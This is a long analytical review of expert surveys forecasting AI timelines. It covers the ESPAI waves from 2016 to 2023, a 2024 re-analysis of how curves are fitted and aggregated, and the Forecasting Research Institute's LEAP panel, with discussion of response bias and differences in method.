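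Anderljung was right about HLMI but, according to his own paper, wrong about the milestones. The years in the fixed-years format changed for the panel too, as the translation example shows, and the paper notes that this made it impossible to test those answers. The team also changed the question from when a milestone would be "feasible" to when it would be "achieved and made public", and the paper mentions no exception for the panel. Panel members in the fixed-probabilities format gave longer times for milestones in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). The new wording could explain that, since a laboratory may be able to do something years before it does so. The strictly comparable evidence on timing is therefore the 49 pairs of HLMI forecasts.

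The objection removes most of the value of the cross-sectional comparison between 2058 and 2060. The milestone comparisons are more informative because the wording changed in a known direction. "Achieved and made public" is harder to satisfy than "feasible", yet the date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones. The forecast for machines writing a bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the forecast for matching the best Putnam entrants moved from 2060 to 2031. Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier date under a harder standard makes it certain that beliefs had changed, but this is too strong, because between 25 and 51 people forecast each milestone in each survey, they were different people, and half of them saw new year boxes.

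The fixed-probabilities answers avoid the problem of the boxes and show the same movement. The median time to a 50% chance fell from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam, from 30 to 15 for the bestseller and from 50 to 20 for proving publishable theorems. Three of the 18 milestones differed significantly on one measure of distance between the curves, and none did on another. For the tasks that moved by decades, the direction of the change is credible, but not the exact number of years.

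Respondents who expected these milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). They apparently didn't base their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for the smaller milestones, so a surprising result in mathematics or writing could move a milestone forecast by decades without changing the HLMI forecast.

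The objection doesn't apply to comparisons within the 2019 survey, because everyone in the new sample read the same definition. The fixed-probabilities format again produced earlier dates for the main question. The regression coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, so forecasts in this format were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The paper mistakenly describes them as 57% shorter. The team adds that none of its regression results would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many variables at once.

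Answers to the reworded impact question are harder to compare. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019, and AI Impacts calls the two questions similar but not identical. The answer options were the same, but most people in 2019 read a different definition before answering. Among the 2019 respondents, those who read the old definition scored the outcome 0.15 lower on the five-point scale than those who read the new one, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.14).

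AI Impacts adopted the panel approach for its 2022 wave. It contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and, where those surveys had assigned questions at random, gave each person the same questions as before.

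## 2022 and 2023: two near-identical surveys and a 13-year shift

AI Impacts ran the second and third ESPAI waves fourteen months apart with almost the same questionnaire. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060 in the 2022 wave and by 2047 in the 2023 wave. In the six years before the 2022 wave, the date had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several competing chatbots came out between the two waves, so many researchers may well have changed their minds. But in 2023 AI Impacts also recruited from more venues, reordered some questions and surveyed some people who had answered before, and any of these differences could have moved the aggregate forecast.

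### How AI Impacts ran the two waves

For the 2022 wave, AI Impacts started with all authors at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, the same two conferences it had used in 2016. Another team wanted to survey the same people, so the two teams randomly split the authors between them.

In 2023 AI Impacts kept the whole list and added four venues: a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. To test whether payment would bring in more answers, AI Impacts first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the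 money to everyone, including the unpaid group.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
| Sampled from | Half the authors at two venues | All authors at six venues |
| Contacted | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responded | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Reached the end | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Usable HLMI forecasts | 461 | 1,714 |
| Usable forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) | 202 | 774 |

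Far more people dropped out partway through the 2022 survey than the 2023 one. This would matter if they had left before the timing questions, but most probably left after them. Each participant was asked to forecast either HLMI or FAOL, and in both waves about 90% of respondents gave a usable answer. In 2022, only 76% answered the question, asked of everyone, on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity.

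### What moved

| Chance and milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50%, HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10%, FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50%, FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts originally published 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues attribute the extra year to small changes in their code and data cleaning. The announcement of the 2022 results, which Stein-Perlman reposted, acknowledged that leaving the much later FAOL answers out of the headline was a source of bias.

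The date for FAOL moved by 48 years, almost four times as far as the date for HLMI, but the wait for each fell by roughly a third, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL.

Shorter-term forecasts moved much less. Across the 32 repeated tasks, of which 21 moved earlier, the average 50% date came forward by one year. The 2023 survey also added seven tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028 and to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years. They expected HLMI, which by definition includes every task, within only 24 years, so their forecasts for single tasks and for all tasks together were still inconsistent.

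To check that the shift was more than sampling noise, Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people in the fixed-probabilities format with Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. The time to a 50% chance was shorter in 2023 by the following amounts:

| Milestone | Years shorter in 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
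| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

These forecasts are in years from the survey, so anyone who kept to the same calendar date would have given an answer about 1.3 years shorter in 2023. After subtracting that, the forecast date for HLMI moved about 11 years earlier. Seven of the 32 tasks showed a statistically significant change, all toward shorter times; chance alone would produce one or two. After correction for all 39 tests the team ran, the HLMI result remains significant but the FAOL result (p = 0.005) does not, though correcting for that many tests is strict for one of the survey's two main questions.

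The one-year shift between 2016 and 2022 was small compared with changes in other answers. The 10% date for HLMI moved four years later, and the 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later. The FAOL figures rest on fewer than 100 answers in 2016 and about 200 in 2022, so some of that movement may be noise. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later in the newer waves. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to about 37 between 2016 and 2022, so on average the field kept roughly the same calendar date until 2022 and moved it only afterwards.

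### The four new venues

If authors at the four added venues expected HLMI sooner than authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the average would have come forward without any change of opinion. Grace and colleagues could check this directly, because the 2023 sample still contained 1,895 people who had published at one or both of the original venues (58%). Another 1,375 had not. (These counts include 492 people who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing.)

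The 50% dates of the two groups differed by three months for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. The published table does not make clear which group was earlier, but this hardly matters for HLMI, since a three-month gap cannot explain a 13-year shift in either direction. For tasks and occupations, the dates differed by 4.5 years for playing all Atari games, 1.3 years for telephone banking, and less than seven months for everything else.

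The comparison rules out the new venues as the cause, but the mix of authors at the two original conferences could still have changed between 2021 and 2022.

### Wording and order

The small edits to task descriptions can't explain the shift either, because Grace and colleagues made them between 2016 and 2022. All 32 repeated tasks had identical wording in 2022 and 2023. The edits could have affected comparisons with 2016, but only for the tasks, since the team did not edit the definition of HLMI.

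Question order is harder to rule out. AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from 2022, and Grace and colleagues report no test of their effect. Order could matter because forecasting several occupations first may be one reason people give such late dates for FAOL.

Two results suggest that question order had a limited effect. The drop-out figures suggest that the timing questions came early in both waves, so few earlier questions could have influenced the answers. The wait for FAOL also shrank by the same proportion as the wait for HLMI, even though participants reached the FAOL question differently, through a series of questions about occupations. To explain the shift, a change of order would have had to shorten both waits by a third, which is possible but unlikely. Only a test that gave random halves of the sample the old and the new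 order could settle the question.

### People who had answered before

Some of the 2023 respondents had taken part in an earlier wave. They may have remembered their old answers or read the published results, and the invitation linked to past surveys. AI Impacts could have matched these people's answers across the two waves to see whether individuals changed their minds, but Grace and colleagues compare the waves only as groups.

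Not many people can have answered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Only 738 people answered in 2022, so they made up at most 27% of the 2023 sample. If all 738 were invited again in 2023 and responded at the usual 15%, about 110 of them took part, or 4% of the sample. Even if remembering the 2022 survey had made each of them give a date 50 years earlier, the average for the whole sample would have been only two years earlier. Some of the other 2023 respondents may have answered in 2016 or 2019, but those two surveys had fewer than 900 respondents combined.

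The comparison between venues also suggests that earlier participation did not have a large effect on forecasts. Authors from the four new venues were much less likely to have received an earlier invitation than authors from the original two, but the two groups' HLMI dates were only three months apart.

AI Impacts makes a similar argument about the survey's risk questions. Adding venues in 2023 reduced the proportion of people who might have seen the survey before, and the answers barely changed.

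### The same question, one year later

The dates in the fixed-years format were one calendar year later in 2023 than in 2022, so a researcher whose views had not changed should have given slightly higher probabilities. Few people are likely to adjust their answers so finely, and anyone who repeated their old probabilities out of habit moved their 50% date a year later. AI Impacts found a shift towards earlier dates, so correcting for this habit would make the change of opinion slightly larger.

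The shift also appears in each question format separately. In the fixed-probabilities format, which shows respondents no years, the time to HLMI fell by 12.5 years. In the fixed-years format, the 50% point was 34 years away in 2023. Its 2022 figure must have been above 37 years, because 37 was the forecast for both formats combined and the fixed-years group gave later dates than the other group in that wave too. The wait therefore fell by more than three years in this format, although Grace and colleagues did not publish a significance test for this drop.

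The team also changed how it handled answers such as "never". In 2022 it replaced them with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100,000,000 years. Because the method averages probabilities, this change should have had almost no effect.

### Who did not answer

In each wave, more than four in five of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. To compare respondents with non-respondents in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

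Missing groups bias the forecast only if they would have given different answers. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but Grace and colleagues report no difference in when they expected it. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would have produced an earlier date.

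The correction is small. Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts the team sorted by region, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If such people responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share is 39 ÷ 0.84, or about 46%. Their forecasts are 11 years earlier, so the extra seven percentage points move the average about 0.8 years earlier, from 2047 to 2046.

The comparison with non-respondents covers only 2023, so nobody knows how strong this bias was in 2022. It probably ran in the same direction, since in all three waves respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. If the bias was equally strong in 2022 and 2023, it makes both dates slightly too late but does not affect the difference between them.

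The figures for industry warrant more caution than those for region. The team could compare industry respondents with other respondents, but not with the industry colleagues who ignored the invitation. People at the companies building the largest models may know about systems that others have not seen, and may be less free to answer.

### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

Critics have argued that the survey has a low response rate, that many participants skipped questions or dropped out, and that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts answers each of these objections in its FAQ.

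The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Its paper cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but from that analysis the team expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. By these comparisons, 15% is normal for a survey of this kind, but the sample can still be biased.

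The complaint about skipped questions is mostly a misunderstanding. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of participants, so low counts do not mean that people refused to answer. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, the rate was 90%. The drop-out objection is stronger for 2022, when 27% of respondents did not finish the survey, but judging by the counts above, it applies less to the timing questions than to later ones.

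Self-selection is the most serious objection. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Some recipients could still have recognized Katja Grace's name or an affiliation with the AI safety community, which works to prevent severe harm from AI. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization. All the combinations she tried had response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, because she also varied other parts of the invitation and sent more of the versions that seemed to work.

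About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 questionnaire left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they declined, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. This confirms that some people decline because of their opinions, but 12 replies are far too few to estimate how many.

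Most of AI Impacts' reply is about the answers on risk, where people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Self-selection could help explain the 13-year shift only if it became stronger between the waves. That could have happened, because AI was in the news far more in 2023, and people who expected rapid progress may have become keener to say so.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In 2023, 7.6% of those asked said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If nobody like them had taken part in 2022, and they expected HLMI 50 years earlier than everyone else, adding this group would have brought the average forward by less than four years. Both assumptions are extreme.

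### Splitting the shift into composition and opinion

The same kind of calculation can divide any change between waves into two parts. If respondents fall into groups, and an average of the groups' dates stands in for the averaged curves of the full method, then

change = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × d₁ + Σ w₂ × (d₂ − d₁),

where w₁ and w₂ are a group's shares of the sample in the earlier and later wave, d₁ and d₂ are its 50% dates, and the sums run over all groups. The first sum is the composition effect, which is zero if the shares stay the same. The second is the change of opinion within groups.

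An analyst can also multiply the change in shares by the later dates, d₂, and the change in dates by the earlier shares, w₁. The total is the same, but the split usually differs a little, so it is best to calculate both.

Only the second version works for the venues, because the 2022 survey did not include authors from the new venues. Their share rose from 0% to 42%, and their HLMI date differed from the other authors' by 0.25 years, so the composition effect is 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.1 years of the 13-year shift. For FAOL, the dates differed by 6.3 years, so the effect is 0.42 × 6.3, or about 2.6 years of the 48-year shift.

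Region could matter more, because the gap between groups is much larger. Grace and colleagues give the regional shares for 2023 but not for 2022, so the first row of the next table is an assumption based on the 2016 wave. According to figures in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, about 25% of respondents in that wave had studied in Asia. Their 50% date was 30 years away, compared with 45 for the whole sample, which implies about 50 years for everyone else and a gap of 20 years. The dates in the second row follow from the overall date of 2047 and the 11-year gap.

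| | Studied in Asia | Studied elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (assumed) | 25%, date 2045.0 | 75%, date 2065.0 | 2060 |
| 2023 (approximate) | 39%, date 2040.3 | 61%, date 2051.3 | 2047 |

Using the 2022 dates, the 14-percentage-point rise in the Asian share accounts for 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 years of the shift, and changes of opinion account for the other 0.39 × 4.7 + 0.61 × 13.7 = 10.2 years. Using the 2023 dates, the rise in the Asian share accounts for 0.14 × 11 = 1.5 years and changes of opinion for 0.25 × 4.7 + 0.75 × 13.7 = 11.5 years. On these assumptions, changes of opinion account for between 78% and 88% of the 13-year shift.

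The calculation can only separate groups that the survey recorded, so any other change in who answered would appear as a change in opinion. But for such a change to explain the remaining ten years, an unrecorded group expecting HLMI 50 years earlier than everyone else would have had to grow from nothing to a fifth of the sample in fourteen months.

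## The 2024 re-analysis: how much the headline year depends on the method

Grace and colleagues computed the 2022 and 2023 forecasts in nearly the same way, so little of the 13-year shift between them comes from the method. The individual dates, 2060 and 2047, depend on it more. In December 2024 AI Impacts released a report in which Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers and tested alternatives at each step. His preferred version puts the 50% date for machines doing all human work at 2073, 26 years later than the published date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

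| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL), published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but Grace and colleagues give 2116. Adamczewski also gives 2116 when he quotes them later in his report, and he doesn't explain the difference. The FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year as it approaches 50%, so a difference of three points or less in the average probability would account for the six years. Small changes in data cleaning or a copying error could explain the gap. The better date to quote is 2116 because it comes from the peer-reviewed paper.

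### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents enter numbers and never see the gamma curve that the published method fits to their answers. Adamczewski objects that earlier analyses gave no reason for choosing the gamma family, which usually cannot match all three answers.

The misfit is small for many respondents but large for those who expect a milestone soon while allowing for a very long delay. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100.

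| Curve | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma, smallest squared error | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Gamma, smallest log loss | 23% | 34% | 92% |
| Flexible curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The squared-error curve matches the first two answers but reaches 90% after less than 18 years, when the respondent had said 100. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the worst fits to the real data, where the curve passed through two answers and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

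Squared error allows this because it counts only the distance between two probabilities. The distance from 90% to 99.98% is ten percentage points, the same as from 50% to 60%, so both misses cost the same. Adamczewski argues for the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the respondent's probability, q is the curve's, and the sum runs over the three answers. As q approaches 100%, ln(1 − q) falls without limit, so a curve pays heavily for near-certainty where the respondent left a 10% doubt. Compared with a perfect fit, the miss at 90% costs more than 25 times as much as the one at 50%.

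The gamma curve still fits poorly with the log loss. In the example, it misses all three answers and now reaches 50% after almost 20 years instead of the 10 that the respondent gave. Adamczewski therefore prefers the "flexible" curves he developed, which pass exactly through every answer. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.

Adamczewski judged that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, but changing the loss function hardly affected the aggregate forecast, and switching to flexible curves affected it only slightly more. Two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalized gamma, gave similar results with both loss functions. The poor fits may have little effect on the average because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the forecast changes so little.

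### Mean or median

Grace and colleagues then combine the individual curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. The three invented respondents from the first section show the difference.

| Years after the survey | Early respondent | The researcher | Late respondent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 12% | 1% | 25% | 12% |
| 25 | 97% | 48% | 7% | 51% | 48% |
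| 50 | 100% | 86% | 21% | 69% | 86% |

In the early years of the forecast, respondents who expect AI soon pull the mean above the median, and in later years those who expect it late pull the mean below. Adamczewski found this crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. The median curve therefore starts later and finishes earlier, which makes it look more confident. For HLMI and FAOL taken separately, his choices of method barely move the 50% date, so the mean and the median differ mostly in the early and late parts of the curve.

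Taking the mean of respondents' probabilities gives a strange 80% date of 2843 for FAOL. If a fifth of respondents think a milestone will never happen, the mean can never rise above 80%, however certain everyone else is. FAOL comes close to this, since 15% of the respondents who gave years said it would take at least 500 years for its probability to reach 90%.

The median has the opposite weakness. Suppose three of five people give a milestone a 5% chance by some year and the other two give it 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 41%. If one person in the majority switches sides, the mean rises to 59%, but the median jumps to 95% even though the group is still almost evenly split. This is a practical problem for FAOL because the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0 and another near 1.

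Adamczewski chose the median because he believed, but had not proved, that it always gives the same result whether an analyst combines the curves vertically, by taking the median probability for each year, or horizontally, by taking the median year for each probability. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability in a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents' curves have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the median of their 50% years has arrived. The same argument works for any other probability.

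A few enormous answers dominate the mean when people answer in years. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option.

### Why he could not average the odds

Another candidate, from research on combining forecasts, is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n respondents, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. It is much more sensitive than the ordinary mean to differences between probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean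 falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%.

A 0% answer has odds of zero, so one such answer among a thousand makes the product zero and brings the result to 0%, even if the other 999 people said 50%. One answer of 100% has infinite odds and brings the result to 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined.

Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are common in the survey. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the people asked gave 0% or a number that rounds to it. Fitted curves add more, because they come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. This rounding turns an extremely confident "yes" into certainty sooner than an equally confident "no", because standard computer arithmetic can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

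An analyst can avoid the breakdown by setting limits, for example by raising every probability below 1% to 1% and lowering every one above 99% to 99%. But the result then depends heavily on the limits. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too tight, since the questionnaire asks people when they would assign a probability of 10% and 90%.

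### Merging the two questions

The headline year moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because Adamczewski pooled the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions before taking the median.

The published curves show why this adds decades. In 2051 the HLMI curve is slightly above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%, so their mean is about 36%. In 2110 they are at 80% and 50%, with a mean of 65%. The mean therefore passes 50% between those years, probably in the 2070s, even with the original gamma curves and averaging.

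The 80% date must instead be due to the use of the median. The mean of two curves always lies between them, so merging alone would have put the date between 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski's date of 2103 is earlier than both, and flexible curves change the result very little.

He starts his case for merging the two questions with their definitions, which are so similar that he treats the questions as two ways of asking about one event. Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which also differ in wording, even though the two formats give 50% dates for HLMI that are 17 years apart. He argues that anyone who refuses to pool the questions would have to refuse to pool the formats as well.

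He also thinks that readers will remember only one number even if the paper gives two, so publishing both lets them choose the one that suits their preconceptions. To see which one they chose, he checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper's 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, and Adamczewski calls the check brief. The check doesn't show that anyone chose the earlier date on purpose. Adamczewski says the paper gives the two results equal prominence, but its abstract puts HLMI first, and some writers may have repeated the first date. Either way, a reader of most of these articles would learn that researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, but not that the occupation questions in the same survey produced 2116.

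The argument against merging is that nobody knows why the answers differ. Grace and colleagues suggest that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions imply. If so, the merged curve doesn't give the date of either milestone. Participants were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the HLMI question, so a merged curve also mixes forecasts that leave out wars and collapses with forecasts that may include them.

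Adamczewski also chose to give the two questions equal weight, resampling the FAOL answers because more than twice as many people forecast HLMI in 2023. Simply pooling the answers would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and made the 50% date of the averaged curves roughly a decade earlier. Equal weight makes sense if we have no idea which question produces better forecasts. But if thinking about surgeons and truck drivers first makes people more realistic, FAOL deserves more weight, and if it merely draws them toward large numbers, HLMI deserves more.

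On balance, the merged date is a good reason not to quote 2047 alone, but it is a weak replacement for the two separate dates. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in merging. His most confident recommendation is to show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the probability that all tasks or occupations would be automated at 1% to 60% by 2048, and at 25% to 100% by 2103. He advises against quoting any single year and suggests saying instead that automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

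### Comparing waves processed in different ways

The effects of these choices can be set beside the change between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

| Choice or change | Effect on the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Squared error or log loss | Hardly any |
| Gamma or flexible curves | Hardly any |
| Mean or median of probabilities, each question separately | Small |
| HLMI in the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format | 2040 or 2057 |
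| HLMI alone, both questions merged, or FAOL alone | 2047, 2073 or 2116 |
| HLMI in 2022 or 2023, same method | 2060 or 2047 |

Two of these choices move the date further than a year of rapid AI progress did. With the same method in both waves, researchers' forecast moved 13 years earlier. Comparing the published 2022 date of 2060 with Adamczewski's 2073, which comes from a different method, would wrongly suggest that it moved 13 years later.

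Merging can also change the apparent trend even when an analyst treats every wave alike. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely moved, while the FAOL date moved later by 26 years, so a merged date would probably have moved later. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, so a merged date should have done the same, and the 2023 wave would look like a reversal.

AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in every wave, but the answers must also be processed the same way for the waves to be comparable. The processing has already varied in small ways. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 survey's answers differently and got 2058 instead of 2061, and the ESPAI team changed how it coded "never" between 2022 and 2023. That coding change hardly affects a mean of probabilities, but it would greatly alter a mean of years.

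Running every wave through one program would remove such differences. The earlier analyses used notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced them with tested, open-source Python code that lets users choose the curve, the loss function and the way of combining answers. AI Impacts' announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invites anyone to run their own analysis of the data.

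AI Impacts does not appear to have published such a re-run for 2016 or 2022. Its home page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, links to a "Reanalysis and open-source code" for the 2023 wave but only to the original results for 2016 and 2022. Adamczewski covers only 2023 and reports that AI Impacts plans to use the code for future waves.

It is unclear from the published accounts of the 2024 wave whether AI Impacts re-analysed the older data. Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, while the 2023 paper gives 2060. The difference could come from a new calculation, but AI Impacts first published 2059 for the 2022 wave, so the newspaper or the survey team may have repeated that figure. Portfolio also gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL and still gives 2047 for 2023, so its series does not use Adamczewski's merged date.

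Anyone with the raw answers could easily do most of the re-run, since the gamma curves and both ways of averaging need no special software. The flexible curves are harder because the code gets them from a paid service. Adamczewski stored the service's output for the 2023 answers, so others can reproduce his results for free. Fitting curves to another wave would require the service or a different way of drawing a curve through three points.

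## Since 2025: panels asked again and again

Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2019 to the same people's forecasts from 2016. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a survey designed for such comparisons, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute surveys the same people about once a month and intends to continue for at least three years.

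### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute wanted prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult. ESPAI, by contrast, invites everyone who published at certain venues.

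The institute's list included the most-cited AI authors, researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences, contributors to the largest AI models, economists who study AI, and staff of policy institutes. When too few people answered, the institute extended the list to 4,013 names. Of these, 280 (7%) completed a survey. People already invited probably recommended most of the other 59 experts.

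The panel has two comparison groups. The first is 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of good predictions but not necessarily any expertise in AI. Most of them had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The second is 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, with background figures and written rules for deciding the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on it, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

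The experts who responded were not representative of those invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, which brought the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and the share from top laboratories to 16%. Answers from the laboratory staff, at most 27 people, therefore count about double.

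The weighting left the typical forecast unchanged and moved no forecast by more than 0.38 standard deviations. It cannot correct for differences in opinion that are unrelated to the recorded traits. It also gives the four kinds of expert equal influence, so computer scientists have only a quarter of the weight in LEAP's "median expert" forecast. The institute found few significant differences between the four groups, but comparing LEAP with ESPAI still means comparing a mixed group with researchers who publish on AI.

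### When the panel expects to agree that AGI exists

The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
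- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, but the year at 2047.

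The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives a rough correction:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because the medians come from separate answers and the calculation assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

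The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the date for HLMI from the 2023 ESPAI wave, but the two forecasts differ substantially. HLMI must do physical work and be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's system doesn't have to do physical work and may cost five times as much as human workers. LEAP's standard is harder in one respect, since the system must beat the top tenth of professionals. The ESPAI date, unlike the superforecasters', is not conditional on the system arriving this century.

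LEAP also has no earlier answer to compare with 2050. The institute asks the same people every month, but mostly about new subjects, such as science in the second wave and robotics in a later one. Waves 9 and 10 covered catastrophic risks (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and health and wealth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The first question the institute repeated was about AI's overall effect on society.

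### The same people nine months later

That question uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The institute used these answers to calculate each person's expected level.

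| People who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
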